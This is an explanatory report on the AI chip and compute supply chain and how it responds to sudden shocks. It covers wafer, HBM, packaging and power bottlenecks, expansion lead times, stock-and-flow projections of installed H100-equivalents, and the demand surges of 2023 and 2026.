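# How the supply of AI chips and computing power responds to a sudden shock

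## What AI compute supply consists of, and what counts as a shock

AI compute is the computing power that specialised processors supply for training and running artificial-intelligence models. These processors, called AI chips or accelerators, include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. A chip supplies compute only once it is installed in a data centre, connected to other chips and powered. The supply of compute therefore depends on a long chain of factories, builders and power companies. A sudden event anywhere in that chain, or a sudden change in demand, can alter how much compute exists and who has it.

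Demand for AI chips has exceeded supply for several years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that leaders at most of the major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get. Any shock today would hit an industry already short of chips.

### From wafer to working server

Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC also makes AI chips for Google, Amazon and AMD. It prints the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many copies of the same processor. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The finished wafer is cut into individual processors, called logic dies.

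A processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. According to Epoch AI, HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the processor in a packaging process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). TSMC controls both the wafer step and the packaging step.

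The substrate in that name is a small layered board that carries power and signals in and out of the package. It sits on a larger circuit board with other parts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset on the inputs to AI chips, includes the substrate and circuit board in each chip's auxiliary costs. It tracks quantities only for wafers, CoWoS and HBM, so a substrate shortage would not show up in its figures until chip output fell.

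Server makers then combine the boards with thousands of cheaper networking, cooling and electrical parts to build servers and racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a study by Bank of Italy economists, lists Supermicro, Hewlett Packard and Dell among these firms, along with contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn. It describes this part of the chain as much harder to trace than the rest because it involves so many components. Assembly takes place in Asia, in the United States and in countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico.

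Most of the finished servers go to a few very large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Several of these companies rent much of their compute to others, so they own more than they use. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to the trade-data summary in Epoch AI's running list of hardware findings, *AI chips*.

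The last input is electricity. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a million of them draw about one gigawatt. Servers, networking and cooling also use power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, puts a site's total power at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* first published a world total, the chips in it would have drawn over 10 gigawatts by themselves, which implies more than 20 gigawatts for the sites. New chips stay unused until their site has a grid connection or its own power plant.

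China has a partly separate supply chain. US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, so its Ascend chips come from other factories. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

### How concentrated each step is

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. One firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, and a firm with a 90% share contributes 8,100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI industry and found that concentration rises steeply towards the upstream end of the chain.

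| Layer | Index | Equal-sized firms that would give this score |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |

The right-hand column is calculated from the index. US antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Some raw materials score even higher than packaging. Gallium, a metal produced almost entirely in one country, scores close to 9,800.

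Akimitsu also argues that the danger in these upstream layers is losing an input altogether, because a higher price for it barely changes the cost of the final product. This is more persuasive for lithography or gallium than for HBM, which makes up a large part of what a chip costs. Still, Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers by component use spent only about $53 billion on components in 2025. The industry's total capital spending on AI was heading for almost $1 trillion a year in 2026, so buyers can absorb a steep rise in the price of memory, but they cannot build a chip without it.

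The number of suppliers does not settle which step limits output at a given moment. For that one has to compare quantities. If each chip needs w units of wafer, h of HBM and p of packaging, and the industry can supply W, H and P of them in a quarter, then:

chip output ≤ the smallest of W/w, H/h and P/p

The input that gives the smallest of these numbers is the binding constraint. If there are enough wafers for 130 chips but only enough packaging for 100, output is at most 100, and more wafers would add nothing. In 2025 the bottlenecks were packaging and HBM rather than logic dies, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. So although TSMC's hold on advanced wafers is very strong, a sudden increase in wafer capacity that year would have produced few extra AI chips. The same test applies further down the supply chain, where the scarce item may be a building or a power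 connection.

### The installed base and the yearly flow

Discussions of chip supply often mix up two quantities. The installed base is the stock of all AI chips in working order at a given time. The flow is the number of new chips that arrive in a year. The two are linked by a simple formula:

K(next year) = K(1 − d) + A

Here K is the installed base, d is the share of it that owners retire during the year, and A is the year's additions. Bombing a factory lowers A, while bombing a data centre lowers K directly.

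Counting either of them requires a common unit, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e.

This is a specification on paper, and real performance can differ, especially when companies run models rather than train them. Running models also depends on memory and on communication between chips. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute capacity had grown 2.6 times.

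Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the most recent published total for the stock, about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The number of physical chips that the five largest designers had shipped by then was, by coincidence, also about 20 million. The H100e total counts sales, so it includes chips that were not yet installed. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year, and if it takes two, about 12 million. Under those assumptions, between a fifth and two fifths of all the AI compute ever sold was not yet running. The estimates are also rough in other ways, with most of Epoch AI's confidence intervals for individual chips spanning a factor of about two.

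Epoch AI lowered its estimate of growth in new AI compute in October 2026, but the older figure is still in circulation. Early in the year, it had fitted a single trend to all sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months. It now estimates that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. The older estimate was higher because it included 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a pause between product generations, as Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

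Growth this fast makes the installed base very young. Suppose that additions grow by a factor g every year and that nobody retires any chips. If this year's additions are 1, last year's were 1/g, those of the year before were 1/g², and so on. The whole stock is the sum of this series, which is g/(g − 1). This year's share of the stock is therefore:

1 ÷ [g/(g − 1)] = 1 − 1/g

With g = 2.5, about 60% of the installed base is less than a year old. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which would mean that two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year.

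The formula also gives a rough projection of the stock. A tripling to 20 million H100e means that about 13 million were added during 2025. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, or about 33 million, the stock will reach about 53 million by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, but some of the 2026 data suggest that the scale is plausible. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of all the AI compute sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

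Retirements barely affect this calculation. If owners scrapped 5% of their chips during 2026, the loss would be 1 million H100e, compared with 33 million added. Epoch AI therefore leaves retirements out of its totals. Retirements would begin to matter if additions fell sharply.

For the same reason, a shock to the factories currently does more damage than a proportionally equal shock to the data centres. Destroying a tenth of the end-2025 stock would remove 2 million H100e, about three weeks of additions at the projected average rate for 2026. Halving the additions in 2026 would leave the end-2026 stock about 17 million H100e, or 31%, below the projection. However, destroying data centres would reduce the stock at once, while the shortfall from lost factory output would build up over months.

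### Capability shocks and security shocks

A capability shock is a sudden demonstration that AI can do much more than people had thought, which changes demand, policy or both. A security shock is a sudden attack, accident, war, blockade or ban that cuts supply or changes who may buy, make or use chips.

Each kind of shock is named for its cause, and either can increase or reduce the supply of compute. After a breakthrough, companies may rush to order more chips, as they did in 2023, but a government alarmed by the same breakthrough may put a legal limit on large data centres. A war may destroy chip factories or close the sea routes to them, which is the most discussed case because of Taiwan's role in chipmaking. But a war may also lead a government to fund a crash programme that expands production far beyond what the market would have supported.

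A few events fall close to the line:

- The HBM shortage of late 2025, which a Micron executive called the worst mismatch between supply and demand in his 25 years in the industry, was not a shock in this sense, because it grew out of a steady rise in demand and had no single triggering event.
- An export ban that buyers see coming still counts as a security shock, but part of the response comes early: in the last quarter of 2024, Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled HBM ahead of new US controls, and the share of world supply that Epoch AI could not assign to the main chip designers rose to about 38%.
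- A damaging cyberattack by an AI system would be a shock of both kinds, since it would reveal a new capability and could also prompt restrictions on who may use chips.

The size of a shock also depends on where one measures it. In April 2025 the US government extended its export controls to the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in the Chinese market. By Epoch AI's estimates, sales of the H20 fell from about 362,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 153,000 in the second and 17,000 in the third. For Chinese buyers who relied on the H20, this was close to a complete loss of supply. The H20 had made up about 30% of the AI chips that Nvidia sold in the first quarter. But it was a weak chip by design, and it accounted for only about 3% of the computing power in those sales. Nvidia's total kept growing, from about 1.7 million H100e in the first quarter to about 2.4 million in the third. (These shares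 and totals are arithmetic from the same estimates. They count only raw operations, so they may understate what the H20 was worth for running models.)

A ban can thus remove nearly all of one product from one country while barely changing the world total. Smuggling also weakened the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

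### Four ways supply can respond

The fastest response is to get more useful work from existing chips. Owners can fill idle hours, postpone less urgent work and prioritise the most valuable tasks. This changes nothing in the stock-and-flow formula, because K stays the same. There is probably little room for this now. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the utilisation of existing data centres as high, and when Epoch AI reviewed the market in May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year.

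The next source of extra supply is existing stocks. Nvidia and AMD hold inventories of finished chips, half-finished chips and raw materials. Google and Amazon hold no finished chips themselves, although their manufacturing partners do. The largest reserve may be the compute that buyers have paid for but not yet switched on, some 4 to 8 million H100e at the end of 2025. Faster installation would turn part of it into working compute without new production. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Once a stock is used up, supply falls back to the rate of production.

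Diversion moves existing chips or factory capacity from one use or customer to another. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e that belonged to its competitor xAI. This increased Anthropic's compute but not the world's total. Diverting factory capacity is slower, but it increases the number of AI chips by reducing the output of other goods. TSMC also makes smartphone processors, and the three HBM producers supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles. This kind of diversion was already under way in 2025, when demand from AI companies pushed up memory prices across those industries.

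Building new capacity is the slowest of the four responses and can take years if it requires a new factory. It is also the only one that can permanently raise total output without taking capacity from other products. Wafer, memory, packaging and electricity capacity have to grow at about the same time, because a new plant at one step doesn't raise total output while another step is the bottleneck.

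## How long each step takes to expand

Adding capacity is the slowest response to a shock, and the delay varies greatly between steps. Capacity lead time, the time from deciding to add production capacity to the first extra output, ranges from under a year for some machines to five years or more for some power supplies. Cycle time, the time one unit takes to pass through an existing factory, is a matter of months for AI chips.

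### What is already in the pipeline

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before. Chip designers need the HBM by the time packaging begins, so they must also have it at least eight weeks before shipping. For its component dataset, Epoch AI uses a shorter logic lag of 10 weeks, counted from the day the wafer is finished. Testing and cutting the dies then takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and final tests take about eight more. These are modelling assumptions, and each has a plausible range several weeks wide.

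If demand jumps today, nearly all the chips that ship in the next eight weeks are already in packaging. For about the first 16 weeks, the number of new chips depends on dies that TSMC was going to make anyway, so sellers can only change which customers get them and run down inventories. After that, extra orders lead to extra chips only up to the factories' spare capacity, and the remaining orders wait in a queue.

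The two are also linked. The number of units inside a production line equals its output rate multiplied by the cycle time, a relation known as Little's law. Turned round, it gives:

output rate = places in the line ÷ cycle time

When a production line has a fixed number of places, anything that makes each unit take longer reduces output, and a new product can do this. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long. If each chip took four times as long, a hundred test machines that handled a hundred chips an hour would handle only 25. The loss in computing power is smaller than the loss in chips, because a Blackwell chip does much more work than a Hopper chip.

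### Wafers

Chipmakers made most AI chips up to 2025 with the 5-nanometre family of manufacturing processes, which the 3-nanometre family is now replacing. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (April 2026) that a new wafer factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. A fab approved today would therefore produce its first wafers in two to three years and reach full output in three to five.

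On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, Wei gave a longer figure of five to seven years for taking a new generation of process from development through construction to high-volume production. A company adding a fab for an existing process wouldn't have to go through all of those stages, but a newcomer to advanced chipmaking would.

Because of these delays, the wafer supply of 2026 largely reflects decisions made several years earlier. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, a newsletter analysis from January 2026, points out that TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, just as the release of ChatGPT was setting off a rush of investment by the cloud companies. In remarks Stratechery quotes, Wei said the 2026 budget, then $52–56 billion, would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. He expected a significant increase in 2028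 and 2029. TSMC has since raised the budget to $60–64 billion.

Fabs already under way start producing sooner. In April, TSMC described three additional 3-nanometre fabs, with volume production due in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. The Arizona building was already complete in April but was still more than a year away from volume production.

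TSMC can also increase output from its existing fabs, and is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and sharing capacity between process generations. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, relayed a report that monthly 3-nanometre capacity rose from around 130,000 wafers in early 2026 to 160,000–175,000 in the second quarter. The starting figure is plausible, since Epoch AI's revenue-based estimate works out at about 133,000 a month for the end of 2025. If the report is right, TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity grew by roughly a quarter to a third in a few months without a new fab.

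Part of that gain comes at the expense of other AI chips, however. Blackwell belongs to the 5-nanometre family, so each converted tool takes capacity from a line that could have made Blackwell dies. TSMC can also repeat the conversion only so many times. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines at more than 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026. They identify cleanroom space, the dust-free floor on which the tools stand, as the real limit. TSMC has to build more cleanroom space before it can install more tools, and they did not expect the company to meet demand fully for another two years.

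Tools may be a second limit, though TSMC's executives have given different accounts. On TSMC's July call, its chief financial officer said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the expansion plans, because TSMC prepares capacity with its tool suppliers well in advance. In early December, at a ceremony in Arizona, Wei told his customers that TSMC could not make enough wafers because toolmakers had not delivered enough machines. He named ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to *苏姿丰当场向魏哲家要晶圆，AMD 承诺协助台积电美国新厂满产*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Wei was joking, with those suppliers in the audience, so the remark is weak evidence by itself. But it fits reports in the autumn of longer waits for equipment, after TSMC had almost doubled its estimate of the tools it needed.

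EUV machines are the hardest of these tools to replace because ASML has no competitor. An analyst on the July call said ASML had announced the day before that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028. A fab that needs machines beyond ASML's present output would therefore wait roughly two years for them, about as long as it takes to construct the building.

### Memory, boards and power

According to Chiam and colleagues, HBM makers, like wafer makers, are short of cleanroom space, so a large expansion has to begin with constructing a building. Each AI chip also needs more memory than before. Nvidia's Rubin carries 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, so HBM supply has to grow by half just to make the same number of chips. If the number of chips also grows by half, HBM supply has to rise to 2.25 times its old level.

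Memory makers can increase HBM output faster by converting lines that now make ordinary memory, but each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, and the newest generation may take nearly four times as much. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. At a three-to-one ratio, the wafers used for that memory would yield only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of that year's demand. Memory makers also have less reason to switch than they used to, because ordinary memory has become about as profitable as HBM.

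Circuit boards are a much cheaper part, but some of the longest waits are for them. The Russian technology site The Geek relays a Nikkei Asia report that some board orders now take 30 months, and that one supplier could not fill a new order until the end of 2028. These waits include the time needed to fill earlier orders, so they don't show how long it takes to build a board factory. The figures also come largely from personal computer makers, who complain that AI customers are outbidding them, so AI buyers probably have a shorter wait.

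But the board makers depend on suppliers for copper-clad laminate, which is made with a special glass fibre. One leading laminate supplier plans to triple its capacity by 2028, but its order book is filling up to 2030. Unimicron, which makes the substrates that sit under the chips, plans to expand 2.5 times over three years. Earlier in 2026, an executive at the chip designer Broadcom described boards as an unexpected bottleneck and said that lasers for optical connections were also in short supply, according to Jacobs in *Broadcom sounds the alarm*.

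Finished servers then need a site with a building, cooling equipment, transformers that step down the grid's voltage, and either a grid connection or its own gas turbines. The building shell usually goes up faster than the power supply. Manufacturers build large transformers and turbines to order, and a grid connection depends on the local utility, so the wait for power varies much more from place to place than the wait for a fab. Wei said in January that a cloud company had told him it began working on its power supply five to six years earlier. This is only a rough indication of the whole delay, because it is second-hand and describes when planning started. A company in a hurry could move faster, especially if it generates its own power.

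| Step | Reported time | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| New fab, existing process | 2–3 years to build, 1–2 more to ramp up | TSMC, April 2026 |
| New generation of process | 5–7 years, including development | TSMC, July 2026 |
| EUV machines | ASML expansion due in 2028 | Analyst on the TSMC call, July 2026 |
| HBM lines | New cleanroom space has to come first | Chiam and colleagues, March 2026 |
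| Chipmaking and packaging tools | Up to 8 months, previously 3–6 | Tom's Hardware, autumn 2026 |
| Circuit boards | 30 months for some orders | The Geek, 2026 |
| Data-centre power | 5–6 years from the start of planning | Wei, quoted by Stratechery, January 2026 |

Only the first two rows come from a producer's statements about its own factories. The tool and board figures come from second- or third-hand press reports.

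### Why packaging grows fastest

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so all figures for it come from analysts and the press. These figures agree fairly well up to 2025 and diverge after that.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (estimates) | 90,000–140,000 | 1.3 to 2 times |
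| 2027 (reported targets) | 200,000–227,000 | 1.5 to 2.1 times |

Growth rates up to 2025 use the midpoint of each range. The figures up to 2025 and the lower part of the 2026 range (90,000–110,000) are those Epoch AI uses. The upper part (120,000–140,000) comes from a June report by TrendForce (2026), which adds another 50,000–60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at TSMC's partners. For 2027, Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* cites a figure of 200,000 from Taiwan's China Times, while Tom's Hardware gives 227,000. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* gives a slower forecast, with capacity rising from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 two years later, or about 41% a year.

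Advanced wafer production grew much more slowly than CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI's estimates for TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers add up to about 753,000 in the last quarter of 2024 and 976,000 a year later, an increase of 30%, while CoWoS capacity grew by almost 90%.

One reason for the difference is cost. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) notes that packaging needs relatively little capital spending. TSMC assigned 70–80% of its $60–64 billion budget for 2026 (roughly $42–51 billion) to advanced wafer processes, and only 10–20% (roughly $6–13 billion) to packaging, testing, mask making and other items together.

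Packaging is also easier to do elsewhere. CoWoS places the processor and memory on an interposer, a layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. This wiring is far coarser than the patterns on the processor, so older factories can make it without EUV machines. GlobalFoundries, which does not make leading-edge chips, has agreed to produce interposers for TSMC in the United States and is due to ramp up output in the first half of 2028. Packaging firms such as Amkor and ASE can take over some of the work, and Intel has a rival technology called EMIB-T. The analysts cited by TecnoAndroid estimate Intel's capacity at the equivalent of 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028.

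The number of packaging wafers is only a rough guide to the number of chips, because packages are getting larger and fewer fit on each wafer. Larger packages also hold more computing power. The compute added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while CoWoS capacity grew by a factor of about 1.9 in 2025. Roughly a third more computing power per wafer would explain the difference. In a surge, a factory can therefore add compute by switching to a better chip, even if its wafer count stays the same.

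### How the bottleneck moves

When several tasks follow one another, their times add up. When they start together and all of them are necessary, the job takes as long as the slowest:

time to extra output = the largest of t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on

The same delay can hold up production or have no effect, depending on whether the rest of the fab is ready. Suppose a fab takes 30 months to build and its tools take eight months to arrive. If TSMC orders the tools in time, cutting their delivery time to three months doesn't speed up production. But if the cleanroom is already built and empty, the same cut brings production forward by five months.

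Expanding one step quickly raises output only until another step becomes the limit. Suppose an industry has enough wafers for 130 chips, enough memory for 115 and enough packaging for 100. If it expands packaging by half within a year, to 150, output rises only to 115 because memory is now the limit, and most of the new packaging capacity sits idle. Adding enough memory for 150 chips would then raise output to 130, the most that the wafer supply allows.

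Similarly, early in the boom since 2023, CoWoS packaging and, at times, power for data centres were scarce. Epoch AI found that in 2025, when packaging and HBM were the bottlenecks, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of each but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. There was little more packaging or HBM for them to take, while phone and computer makers still held most of the advanced wafers.

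That reserve shrank quickly in 2026, when nearly all the main AI chips moved to the 3-nanometre process. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI products will take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are not directly comparable with the 12%, which also counts 5-nanometre wafers. In their view, wafers and memory had replaced packaging and power as the main constraints by March 2026. They calculate that moving a quarter of the smartphone industry's 3-nanometre wafers to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin chips to be made, if there were enough memory and packaging for them.

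Analysts disagree about whether packaging has stopped being the bottleneck. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC sizes its CoWoS lines to match its wafers, since it would gain nothing from packaging capacity it can't fill, and that outside packaging firms can absorb some of the excess. In its June report, TrendForce expects the CoWoS shortfall to narrow from around 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026, which partly supports their argument.

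But a month later, Wei said on the TSMC call that packaging was so tight it was limiting his customers' growth. He was answering a question about Intel's rival technology and had some reason to sound relaxed about competition. However, he added that more packaging capacity elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers, which makes sense only if some customers were ordering fewer wafers because they couldn't get them packaged. In December he told customers that he had no more wafers to share, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*.

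The two statements are easier to reconcile if TSMC does plan the two steps together. Both steps would then run close to full capacity, and a modest change in the mix of products could make either one the bottleneck. If demand surged suddenly, expanding just one step would raise output only slightly before the other limited it.

There is a separate disagreement over what will limit supply by 2030. Stratechery expects it to be wafers, because a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, has very high fixed costs and will always be cautious about building fabs that may stand empty. The resulting shortages cost the cloud companies revenue. In January 2026, TSMC's planned spending was growing more slowly than theirs, and the fabs it pays for now will mostly affect supply from 2028. TSMC has since added about $8 billion to its 2026 budget, and its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said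 in July that spending over the next three years will be far above that of the last three. These increases weaken Stratechery's argument somewhat, although Wei expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030.

The other candidate is power. In January, Wei's customers were telling him to ignore everything except the shortage of silicon. *台積電喊先進製程需求「永無止境」 AI成長呈現拋物線攀升* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that by November one of TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officers said power supply and substrates were bottlenecks too. TSMC has also begun to check its customers' progress on data centres, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

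A rough calculation shows why power could become the main bottleneck. If CoWoS capacity grows from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 260,000 at the end of 2028, and the chips on each wafer draw about as much power as before, each month's output will need nearly four times as much new electricity. If cloud companies need five to six years to prepare a power supply, they had to be planning their 2030 sites by 2024 or 2025, before the chipmakers had made most of their present expansion plans.

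On this evidence, wafers and packaging are likely to limit supply through 2027. From 2028, the limit depends on whether the new fabs arrive on time. If they do, power becomes the more likely limit, though the figure for its lead time is too anecdotal to support much confidence. A long lead time does little harm when companies foresee the need and start early, as some cloud companies did with power. They can't do this for an unexpected shock, which makes the slowest steps more important to watch.

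### What a doubling of additions would gain

The growth trend can be used to calculate how these delays affect the installed base. If the installed base is 1 on the day of a shock and grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will be 2.5ᵗ after t years, with 1.5 added in the first year.

Suppose additions double immediately and stay at twice their trend level. The base then grows by 3 in the first year instead of 1.5, ending the year at 4 instead of 2.5. On the old trend, it would have taken about 18 months to reach 4 (ln 4 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.5 years), so doubling additions puts the industry about six months ahead by the end of the first year.

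If the doubling begins only after s years, the installed base at any later time t is:

K(t) = 2 × 2.5ᵗ − 2.5ˢ

| Time since the shock | Trend | Doubled at once | Doubled after 12 months | Doubled after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 24 months | 6.3 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 36 months | 15.6 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 25.0 |

By the third year, the differences between the three cases are fairly small. The industry that waited 24 months has about 17% less compute than the one that responded at once. The difference is much larger in the first two years. At the end of the second year, compute is still at the trend level with a 24-month delay, but almost twice that level with an immediate response. A delay therefore does the most harm when the outcome of the crisis depends on the compute available in its first year or two.

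Even an industry that permanently keeps its additions at twice the trend can never get more than about nine months ahead of it, because the trend itself doubles additions about every nine months. In the table, the immediate response is 8.7 months ahead after three years, and the response delayed by 24 months is 6.2 months ahead.

The immediate case is also impossible in practice. The installed base is projected to be about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026. Doubling the next year's additions would take about 80 million H100e more than planned, which is more than all the AI compute sold through 2026. Even if every factory in the chain had half its capacity idle, the extra logic dies would take about 16 weeks to become finished chips. With that delay, the base would reach about 3.7 times its starting size after a year, five months ahead of trend.

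Where cleanrooms already exist and the industry only has to order, install and test new tools, the delay could be as short as about 12 months. This would apply first to packaging, and total output would double only if the supply of wafers, memory and power could increase to match. For wafers from a fab not yet begun, the delay would be at least 24 months by Wei's figures, and full output would take three to five years. The trend growth of 2.5 times a year already depends on the fabs, packaging lines and power supplies now under construction, so a surge would need capacity beyond these.

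## How supply answered the demand surges of 2023 and 2026

ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in demand for AI compute in 2023, and AI agents that write software set off another in early 2026. Each surge can serve as a natural experiment in how supply responds to a jump in demand. The chip industry had idle wafer capacity in 2023 and almost none in 2026, so comparing the two years gives some idea of how much spare capacity matters. Neither surge is a clean test, because factories were already expanding both times and some of the extra supply would have arrived anyway.

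### 2023: spare wafers, scarce packaging

The amount of AI compute added each quarter grew sixfold in 2023, led by Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI. The new chip did much more work than its predecessor, so computing power grew faster than the number of chips.

Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) reported in *AI Capacity Constraints* that, as of July that year, weak sales of PCs, phones and ordinary server chips had left TSMC's 5-nanometre lines less than 70% full. Filling those lines could have raised their output by more than 43%, and Nvidia had no trouble getting the wafers it wanted.

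Nvidia ordered wafers well before TSMC could package them. TSMC stored them almost finished in a die bank, which holds partly processed wafers until the customer needs them. A die from the bank needs only a few more steps before packaging, which cuts the wait for a finished chip roughly in half, from the usual 16 weeks or so.

Packaging and HBM had no such reserve. AI chips were already the main use of both, and by Patel and colleagues' account AI companies had used up all the spare capacity in the first quarter of 2023. TSMC could adapt some smartphone packaging machines for steps such as plating and grinding. In June it also opened a packaging plant larger than all its others combined, although most of the floor still had no tools. TSMC must have started building the plant before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so part of the quick response depended on a decision it had made for other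 reasons. Even so, the H100 was sold out until the first quarter of 2024, while Nvidia prepared to ship more than 400,000 a quarter.

Some of the demand was speculative. Patel and colleagues mention start-ups with no proven business, companies unsure whether their product had a market, and Chinese companies stocking up before the United States tightened its export controls. If such orders had made up most of the total, additions of compute would probably have fallen once buyers cancelled. But additions kept growing, and Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much new compute was installed in 2025 as in 2024. This doesn't prove that the original orders were sound, because later growth in demand may have absorbed chips that their first buyers didn't need.

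### 2026: rents rise and capacity sells out

The rent on older chips rose, although in late 2025 most observers had expected it to fall steadily as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise mainly to agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and use far more compute than a chatbot. Image and video generators and freely downloadable models added to the demand. Anthropic's coding agent was among the most popular, and the company's annualised revenue went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about three months later.

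The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Every month, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers of compute, takes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their answers, and checks it against actual transactions, including a few it has arranged itself. It sells price data and helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it benefits from an active market. But its survey covers contracts, which account for most rentals and whose prices are rarely public.

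Almost all of the rise came in February and March. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives ranges with midpoints of about $1.78 in January, $2.08 in February, $2.35 in March and $2.40 in April. The April midpoint was still about a fifth below the early 2023 midpoint of $3.05.

By March it was nearly impossible to rent an H100, an H200 (the same processor with more memory) or a B200 (a Blackwell chip) for any length of time. SemiAnalysis asked providers for clusters of just 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers were sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

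Customers held on to the chips they had. Those renting by the hour wouldn't give up their machines, even after prices rose, because they might not get them back. AI companies renewed old H100 contracts, some until 2028, at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Some renters divided up their clusters and sublet the parts, which put spare machines to use. SemiAnalysis doesn't estimate how much of the hoarded capacity stood idle, so it is unclear how much hoarding worsened the shortage.

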